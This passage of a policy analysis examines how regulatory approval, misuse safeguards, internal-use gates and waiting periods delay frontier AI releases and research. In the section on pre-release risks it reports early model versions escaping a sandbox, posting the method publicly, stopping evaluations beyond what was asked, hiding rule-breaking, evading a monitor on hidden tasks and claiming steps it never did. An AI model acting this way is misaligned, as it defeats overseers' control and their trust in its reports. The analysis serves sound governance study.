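The November proposal goes further. Its main passage, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would let the government block internal training, internal deployment and commercial releases if they presented an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would also have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

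A veto over internal use or training would greatly affect a lab's schedule, because it can delay research as well as revenue.

Amodei prefers this kind of conditional blocking to a cap on the computing power that labs spend on AI research. Under his approach, the government would stop a model only if its capabilities had reached a certain threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. His reasons for opposing a general pause help explain this preference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. He also thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and protect their models. If that is right, a rule that slows every model would needlessly delay those whose developers have done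 the safety work.

The idea is older than this proposal. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place", which cause a delay only if the protections aren't ready.

A lab that prepares early loses only the time the decision takes. Unlike a fixed cap, this rewards early safety work, but the arrangement succeeds only if someone correctly judges whether the protections are good enough.

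*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports two other parts of Amodei's plan that bear on that judgement. First, states could impose stricter rules than the federal government. If several required their own approval, a lab could apply to all of them at once but would have to wait for the slowest. Second, complying with the law wouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it caused through carelessness. A lab with government approval would still have a financial reason to hold back a model it had doubts about.

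### Will anyone say no?

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, expects approvals to fail under pressure. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against a scheme in which a company must argue convincingly that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it addresses their concerns.

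Westover's main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Without an agreed standard, auditors would have to rely on confusing judgements that companies could always dispute, and it would be hard to refuse approval when there was strong pressure to continue. Westover thinks the likely result is "safetywashing", in which companies carry on much as before but with a stamp of approval. Vague standards could also lead auditors to treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

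His second objection would apply even if auditors never made mistakes. A company can create danger without deploying anything, for example if thieves steal its methods or an unreleased model. He compares waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous to deploy with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection, since it covers internal training and requires companies to assess security risks. Westover would rather have limits that don't depend on anyone's assessment of a safety argument, such as a fixed delay before labs may use new models in AI research or a cap on that research's computing power.

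Labs don't always approve their own models. Anthropic held back Mythos, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over its hacking ability. But the companies made these decisions themselves, so these cases don't show what an outside auditor would do when a company was pressing for approval. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its approval requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Westover lists the opposite risk as a smaller concern, that auditors might block a model for too long and let an adversary catch up.

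Researchers have measured how time pressure affects approvals in medicine. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return agreed to review targets, initially six months for priority drugs and 12 for others. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

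| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 is large. If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons, the ratio would imply that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn too. The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems, and the true effect could be much smaller. The deadline also may not have caused the problems. Drugs with difficult safety data probably take longer to review, so they could be approved near the deadline and have more problems later even if nobody rushed.

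FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and argued that the corrected data didn't support its conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors published another analysis, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The evidence is suggestive but contested, and it concerns an agency that has decades of experience and an established method for judging safety, the clinical trial. AI auditors have neither, which gives some support to Westover's concern.

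Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it didn't finish by the deadline, the developer could go ahead without its results. A missed deadline would therefore matter more than it does at the FDA, where the drug still can't go on sale. The deadline would cap the delay, but an understaffed CAISI would miss deadlines and the requirement would have little force. The institute concludes that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questions the plan to create a new industry of private assessors, and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster because there are only about five frontier labs to cover.

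Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, accepts that disputes over such decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

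## When does building safeguards delay a launch?

If a model needs more protection than it has, someone has to build it, and this can take months. How much of that time delays the launch depends on when the work starts and on what else the lab still has to finish:

delay from safeguards = date the safeguards are ready − date everything else is ready for sign-off

If the result is negative, the safeguards have float and skipping them would save no time.

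### What a lab has to build

Labs use several safeguards for models that could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. Misuse classifiers are smaller AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous ones. Account checks let trusted customers past some of these blocks. Monitoring searches traffic for misuse that got through, or for a model acting without permission. Weight protection keeps thieves from copying the model and running it without safeguards.

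Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company builds a classifier. Staff write rules, called a constitution, that classify uses as prohibited, clearly harmless or in between. They use the rules to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then train the classifier on them. None of this requires the new model. The company tested the classifiers meant for its next model on an older one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and paid outsiders who found ways past them.

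Other parts have to wait for the new model. Some newer classifiers, called probes, read the main model's internal activity rather than its text, so engineers must fit them to that particular model. Red-teamers also need to attack the new model and its classifiers together.

Weight protection has to be ready earlier than other safeguards, because thieves can steal a model long before its release. Among other measures, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's files took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 20 gigabytes a day (both invented figures), copying them out would take 100 days, giving the security team time to notice. Engineers can set this limit up knowing only roughly how large the model will be.

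| Safeguard | Work possible before the model exists | Work that needs the model or a late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Write the rules, generate examples, train a classifier and test it on an older model | Fit probes, decide how much to block, attack the model and classifiers together |
| Account checks | Set the criteria and vet customers | Decide which abilities each group of customers may use |
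| Monitoring | Build the logging and alerts, train reviewers | Adjust the alerts to the model's behaviour |
| Weight protection | Almost everything | Very little, and it must be in place before the model is worth stealing |

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards ready in time

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

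After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to have the safeguards ready for its next model, so it had at most three months to prepare them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the threshold, but it had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold.

Three months would have been very little time to build the safeguards from nothing, but Anthropic had begun work on the main parts months or years before anyone knew which model would need them. In July 2023 it wrote about requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. It ran an earlier programme of rewards for finding jailbreaks in 2024, and its researchers published the classifier method in January 2025.

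Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 included more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't mention this work delaying the launch, although it might not have mentioned a short delay.

Because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic could also release Opus 4 before establishing whether the model needed them, and continue the evaluation afterwards. Anthropic noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to the threshold. Without the safeguards, it would have had to finish the evaluation first or release the model without knowing whether its protection was adequate.

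### When a model is more capable than expected

A lab that prepares safeguards early has to guess how capable its next model will be. In the invented schedule from the first section, the safeguards are ready on day 70, the final tests end on day 144 and the model comes out on day 147. Suppose the tests reveal a much stronger hacking ability than expected, and the extra protection takes 40 days to build. Sign-off can't start until day 184, and the release slips by 40 days. The original safeguards had 74 days of float, but the lab couldn't use that time to build the extra protection because it didn't yet know it would need it.

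A lab that ignored the test result could release the model on day 147, so skipping the extra safeguards would save the full 40 days. If the lab had found the ability in a checkpoint on day 110, the extra work would have finished on day 150 and delayed the release by only six days.

OpenAI also planned to slow development of GPT-6 Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 6 August 2026, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for hacking in its policy. It explained this decision the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's earlier models had reached at most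 the "High" level.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 28 days after reaching that conclusion. Work on the new safeguards after the finding could have delayed the launch by at most those 28 days, and possibly less, since OpenAI hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model. OpenAI already had classifiers from GPT-5.6 to build on, but some of the new protection came from training the model itself, which is harder to prepare in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

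### Safeguards as the last open task

Anthropic had been using its ASL-3 classifiers for 18 months when it found that they were no longer good enough for its newest models. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and that this had pushed back some launches (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

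The number of days lost is not public. Johnson's article gives the delay as six weeks, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, shows that this figure refers to the pretraining delay. The passage about classifiers gives no start or end date.

OpenAI's delay in 2025 is easier to measure. The company had planned to release an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, that June. Altman first postponed it by at least a month for a reason unrelated to safety. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025), the researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing".

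The second postponement was for safety. On 11 July Altman wrote that the launch, planned for the following week, would have to wait for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas" (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)). OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August. If the planned date was between Monday 14 July and Friday 18 July, the safety postponement lasted 18 to 22 days. The total delay from June was at least 36 days, so safety doesn't account for all of it.

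Altman explained the delay by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer* (2025). A lab that runs a model on its own servers can improve the classifiers after launch, close accounts or withdraw the model. People who download the weights can run them without the lab's classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. The lab must therefore finish the safety work on an open-weight model by release day, and there are far fewer safeguards it can build. OpenAI spent the extra weeks on testing and review, so unfinished safeguards only partly explain the delay.

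### Claude Mythos Preview: release to a few customers

A lab whose safeguards aren't ready for the public can still release a model to customers it trusts. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them without human help. Anthropic worried that attackers would use it, so it withheld the model from the general public and ordinary business customers.

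About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to Claude Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them $100 million in credits, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

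This kind of release needs much less work on safeguards. Anthropic used probes to monitor for three categories of possible misuse but didn't let them block anything, because these customers were supposed to find flaws. It vetted 50 organisations instead of building a classifier that could reliably tell attackers from defenders among millions of users.

Anthropic still needed that classifier for a general release. Its April plan, quoted by Willison, was to introduce and refine new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Either Anthropic finished the remaining work very quickly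 or its 2 June announcement was too pessimistic.

The public therefore waited 63 days longer than the first partners for a model of this class. Amodei's figure of four months for the Mythos delay is closer to the 105 days, or about three and a half months, between 24 February, when staff first got an early version, and the Fable 5 launch. But the February version was unfinished, so 63 days is a better estimate of how long the safeguards could have delayed the launch. Some of those days may have been spent on other work, since Fable 5 was a newer model and much cheaper to use than Mythos Preview.

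*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* suggests that the model's restricted release was partly a publicity stunt and compares it with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. As long as Mythos Preview outperformed its rivals, Anthropic had little to lose by waiting and could benefit from the attention. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety policy didn't require the restriction.

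Anthropic's staffing suggests that the safeguards were holding up the general release. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on protection against hacking misuse, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company would have little reason to do that if the work could have taken much longer without delaying the release. Anthropic may still have welcomed any publicity.

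### Launching with crude filters

Anthropic also saved time on Fable 5 by accepting less precise classifiers. At first, it blocked nearly everything about biology, which is much quicker than the many rounds of work needed to teach a classifier to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone trying to make a weapon. When a classifier was triggered, an older, less capable model answered instead.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". After the launch, staff rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. The update came out on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, and cut the number of biology requests passed to the older model by about 85% in the company's tests. People with ordinary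 health questions had to put up with the cruder classifier before the update, and professional biology researchers couldn't use the model for much of their work even after it.

A lab short of time can launch with safeguards that block too much, instead of delaying the launch or leaving the safeguards out. Such safeguards protect the public about as well as more precise ones would, but they make the product worse for some customers. This is practical only if those customers are a small part of the market. A filter that blocked nearly all programming requests would have made Fable 5 hard to sell.

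Crude filters can still have gaps. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

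During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company maintains that weaker models, including rivals' models, could find the same flaws, so the danger may have been small. It still lost 19 days, which a measure of delays before launch would not include.

### What safeguards cost to run

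A lab spends time building a safeguard once, then keeps improving it. Running the safeguard uses compute on every request for as long as the model is on sale, but this doesn't delay a launch unless the lab is short of chips.

The most obvious burden of safeguards is the extra computing power they need. Anthropic described the extra computing for its ASL-3 classifiers as "moderate". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025), the research paper behind them, reported an increase of 23.7%. At that rate, a lab with a fixed number of chips could serve about 19% fewer requests.

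Later designs are cheaper because they don't run an expensive classifier on every request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers describe a system in which a cheap probe checks everything and passes only the uncertain cases to a large language model. Roughly:

extra cost per request = cost of the probe + share passed on × cost of the large classifier

If the large classifier added 20% to the cost of a request and the probe passed on 5% of requests, the large classifier would add 1% to costs on average. The Google researchers also found that passing on more cases eventually made the combined system less accurate, although the differences between their methods were uncertain. Anthropic researchers used a similar arrangement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) and cut computing costs to a fortieth of their starting design's.

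Newer models may need more monitoring, which would push the computing power required back up. OpenAI checks all of Astra's work with outside tools for signs that the model is acting without permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power this takes only as "significant".

Safeguards also affect customers when a classifier blocks a harmless request. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the 2026 system, the refusal rate was 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Fable 5's much broader filters were triggered more often. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions switched to the older model. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and some of the blocked ones were presumably dangerous.

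Staff time is harder to classify as part of building safeguards or running them. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Customers waited longer for those features, even where no model came out late.

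## Does holding a model back slow the research that follows it?

Delaying only the public release of a model usually doesn't slow later research much, because the lab's researchers can use the model in the meantime, though the lab gives up sales and outside feedback. A rule that keeps the model from the researchers slows them down, but by less than the length of the wait, because they still have the previous model.

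### What a delayed release costs

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The first outside partners got it 42 days later, on 7 April, and the public had to wait until June for a model of this class. Staff used the model widely and found that it handled harder tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, and more reliably.

In the meantime Anthropic couldn't sell the model to ordinary customers or learn from their use of it. Its own staff provided some of the missing feedback. They ran into a few dozen significant incidents, and Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response.

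However, staff at an AI company mostly write code and do research, so they can't show the lab how a model performs in a hospital or a law firm. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) quotes Tom Reed's argument that, outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will come only from using models throughout the economy. If Reed is right, holding models back for long enough would slow research too. Lost revenue could also slow research by leaving the lab with less money for chips. A six-week delay is probably too short for either effect to matter much.

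The gap between what a lab has and what the public can use is now large enough to measure. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, measures it in points on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many tests. From late February to late September 2026, the best model available to most Anthropic employees was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one, or 5.4 points if the calculation allows for the time when Fable 5 was offline. How much time that lead represents depends on how fast models improve. At a hypothetical 20 points a year, employees would have been about three months ahead.

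Brinton thinks labs should do their research only with models they have released. Outsiders could then see what the labs were working with, and the labs could keep earning revenue. But a model would have to meet every requirement for release before researchers could use it. Under this rule, Anthropic's researchers could not have used Mythos Preview, their best model, in February, and an extra month of work on misuse filters would have made them wait another month for it. Labs would therefore have a much stronger reason to rush their release tests.

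### What can go wrong before release

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that a smart model with aims its developers don't want "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test that involved no customers.

Early versions of Mythos Preview also caused trouble inside Anthropic, which a gate on public release would not have prevented. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation and it stopped every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running. Anthropic is fairly confident that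 the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal.

Hobbhahn's argument is weaker for misuse. A criminal who wants help with hacking needs access to the model, so keeping it from the public still protects people unless someone steals the weights. A lab worried about both dangers needs a gate before internal use as well as one before release.

Anthropic introduced a gate of this kind for Mythos Preview. Previously, staff could use a new snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. This time Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review, during which only a small group of testers could use it, and not in tools such as Claude Code, where a model can act on the company's systems.

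Testers ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel during those 24 hours. One checked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities. Another replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The testers combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The testing and review can't have delayed internal use by much more than a day.

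The testers found no evidence of consistent unwanted goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal its weights, even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps and claimed to have done them.

The review missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic blames this partly on its automated tests, which didn't imitate very long working sessions well. A small group of testers also couldn't match the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model, and the one-day limit encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Anthropic concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot. It still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

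Some of the missed behaviour was also very rare. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. The chance of seeing such an event at least once is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − rate)^(number of interactions)

If exactly one in 100,000 interactions contained a case, testers who examined 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of finding one. They would need to examine about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Extending the review from one day to 14 would therefore help only if the testers used the time to run many more sessions, including long ones.

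Anthropic has since restricted another model for longer. In the November essay that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The passage doesn't name the model or give the length of the delay.

### The cost of a single wait

Suppose a lab has trained a new model but has to wait before using it for capabilities research. The researchers carry on with the old model. Once the wait is over, they have done some work that the new model would have helped them do faster, and the time lost is the difference:

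time lost = length of wait − length of wait × (old speed ÷ new speed)

time lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model makes research 10% faster, research without it runs at 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%, of the new speed. Holding the model back for 60 days therefore delays research by about 9% of 60 days, or about 5.5 days.

| How much faster the new model makes research | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
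|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 12 | 18 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | 7 | 30 | 45 |

The lab loses less time than the full wait as long as its researchers can do something useful without the new model. A well-organised lab could lose less than the table shows by first doing the work that benefits least from the new model. It could also run safety tests during the wait. If it already kept new models from staff for 14 days of testing, a 14-day waiting period would add no further delay.

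"Speed" here means how fast the research advances, not how fast the researchers work. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which a new AI model doesn't supply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so an AI model that makes researchers 21% more productive makes research only 10% faster.

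Training compute also contributes to progress, separately from researchers' discoveries. Cotra therefore estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' labour four to nine times to double a lab's overall progress. The required speed-up may be nearer ten times by now, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Entering that labour figure in the formula would greatly exaggerate how much progress a lab loses by waiting.

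### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The best public evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

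The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

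The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. The faster trend becomes clear only when one includes the unreleased models. So holding a model back can hide progress from outsiders without stopping it.

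METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its earlier speed without AI. All its AI help together would then make progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 / 1.2).

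A waiting period takes away much less than that, because the lab loses only the latest improvement. If four successive models (a number chosen for illustration) had contributed equally to the factor of 1.67, each would have made research about 14% faster. Waiting 60 days to use one of them would set the lab back about seven days.

### Why repeated waits add up

Delaying one model also delays its help in building the next. In another invented example, each new model takes 90 days of research at the lab's original speed, and each makes research 50% faster than the one before. The 50% gain is larger than the rough figure for Anthropic, but it makes the effect easier to see.

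| Model | Day finished with no wait | Day finished with a 14-day wait | Day finished with a 60-day wait | Delay from the 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 days |
| 2 | 150 | 155 | 170 | 20 days |
| 3 | 190 | 199 | 230 | 40 days |
| 4 | 217 | 231 | 270 | 53 days |
| 5 | 234 | 253 | 303 | 69 days |
| 6 | 246 | 270 | 330 | 84 days |

If the lab doesn't wait, it uses model 1 from day 90 and finishes model 2 in 60 days. If it waits 60 days to use model 1, it does two-thirds of the work on model 2 at its original speed during the wait, then finishes the rest in 20 days with model 1's help. Model 2 therefore arrives 20 days late. Model 3 starts 20 days late, and the next wait delays it by another 20.

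The wait slows the lab by a larger proportion as its models improve, because the wait stays the same length while the research gets faster. Model 2 takes 80 days to build instead of 60, but model 6 takes 27 instead of 12. On day 270 the lab has finished model 4 but is still using model 2, because model 3's wait doesn't end until day 290.

Amodei compares a waiting period to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The comparison fits this example quite well, because the wait has little effect on a slow lab but a large effect on one whose models are rapidly speeding up its research.

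### Proposed waiting periods

Amodei's November proposal includes a legal waiting period for significantly more capable models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, but a government agency could make it much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without people taking part or understanding what is happening. Amodei thinks this may be possible soon and would be dangerous.

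Anthropic has committed to a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. As worded, the commitment wouldn't stop Anthropic from selling the model during those two weeks. Customers could have it before its own capabilities researchers did, the reverse of what happened with Mythos Preview.

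Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude remained before the company lost control, and all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would delay that loss of control by 84 days in total. Research would continue during the waits, so the actual delay would be shorter, at about eight days with a 10% speed-up per model. Häggström also criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

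How much a waiting period slows research depends heavily on when it starts. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while training continued. If a waiting period applied only to finished models, researchers could again work with early versions and would lose very little while the final version was held back.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for every checkpoint of a covered model. The lab would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The minimum wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because some problems in more capable models take longer to find.

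The lab could keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking the next checkpoint's training because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research on better methods would also continue during a training pause, so progress could jump when training resumed. An auditor could allow early use of a checkpoint in an emergency, for example if another model was already doing damage and the new one could counter it.

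A lab might also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "significant". annawang's rule makes this difficult because it compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so five small improvements would count as one large one. The rule depends on the lab reporting its results honestly, though, and the proposal leaves the penalty for misreporting undecided.

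### How much time the forecasters expect waits to buy

Two groups have estimated how these waits would affect the overall pace of AI. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for two milestones: a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could fully automate AI research, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

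| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
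| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The estimates are consistent with each other, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. The delays they estimate are longer mainly because superintelligence is the last milestone, so more waits accumulate before it.

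A rough calculation helps explain where such numbers come from. If a wait applies to every small improvement, researchers are always using models that are, say, 14 days old. Each day they lose a fraction of their progress that depends on how much research has sped up over the past 14 days. Adding up these losses gives, for short waits:

total delay ≈ length of wait × ln(research speed at the milestone ÷ research speed at the start)

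Here ln is the natural logarithm. If research became ten times faster by the time it reached the milestone, ln(10) would be 2.3 and a 14-day wait would cause a delay of about 32 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days corresponds to research becoming about 14 times faster, and the AI Futures Project's two and four weeks correspond to speed-ups of roughly 2.7 and 7.4 times. The approximation is worse for long waits. For a 60-day wait and a 14-fold speed-up, it gives 159 days, well above the modelled 126.

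The modelled delay depends mostly on how much the forecasters expect AI to speed up research. If research only doubled in speed, a 60-day wait would delay progress by about 42 days in total. A wait causes the least delay in scenarios where AI progress would be slowest anyway.

The date of the milestone affects the number of days less than it affects how much those days matter. ronbodkin built a variant of the AI Futures model that separates two parts of research judgement. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, which AI can learn from feedback. The other is knowing whether a good test score means the model is really useful, which is harder to measure and so harder for AI to learn.

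If AI improves slowly at the second skill, the variant puts the automation of nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If AI improves equally fast at both, the date is June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median of July 2027. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months starting in January 2027 would increase the time until July 2027 by more than half, but the time until February 2029 by a fifth at most.

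The AI Futures Project's estimates for the long wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland calls this assumption generous. Congress has passed no such law, and Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

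The 14-day estimates apply only if a lab continues the practice for as long as AI is speeding up its research, but Anthropic has called it an experiment. If its competitors don't adopt it, Anthropic may fall a few weeks behind with little change in when the most advanced models arrive.

Gould and Bostock mainly object that the proposal falls far short of Amodei's own goal. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait produces 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, so at that rate a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would actually need to be longer, because the delay per day of waiting falls as waits get longer, from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait.

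Lifland also wants a longer period but welcomes the 14-day trial as practice. The AI Futures Project has discussed allowing labs to do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

### The delayed pretraining run

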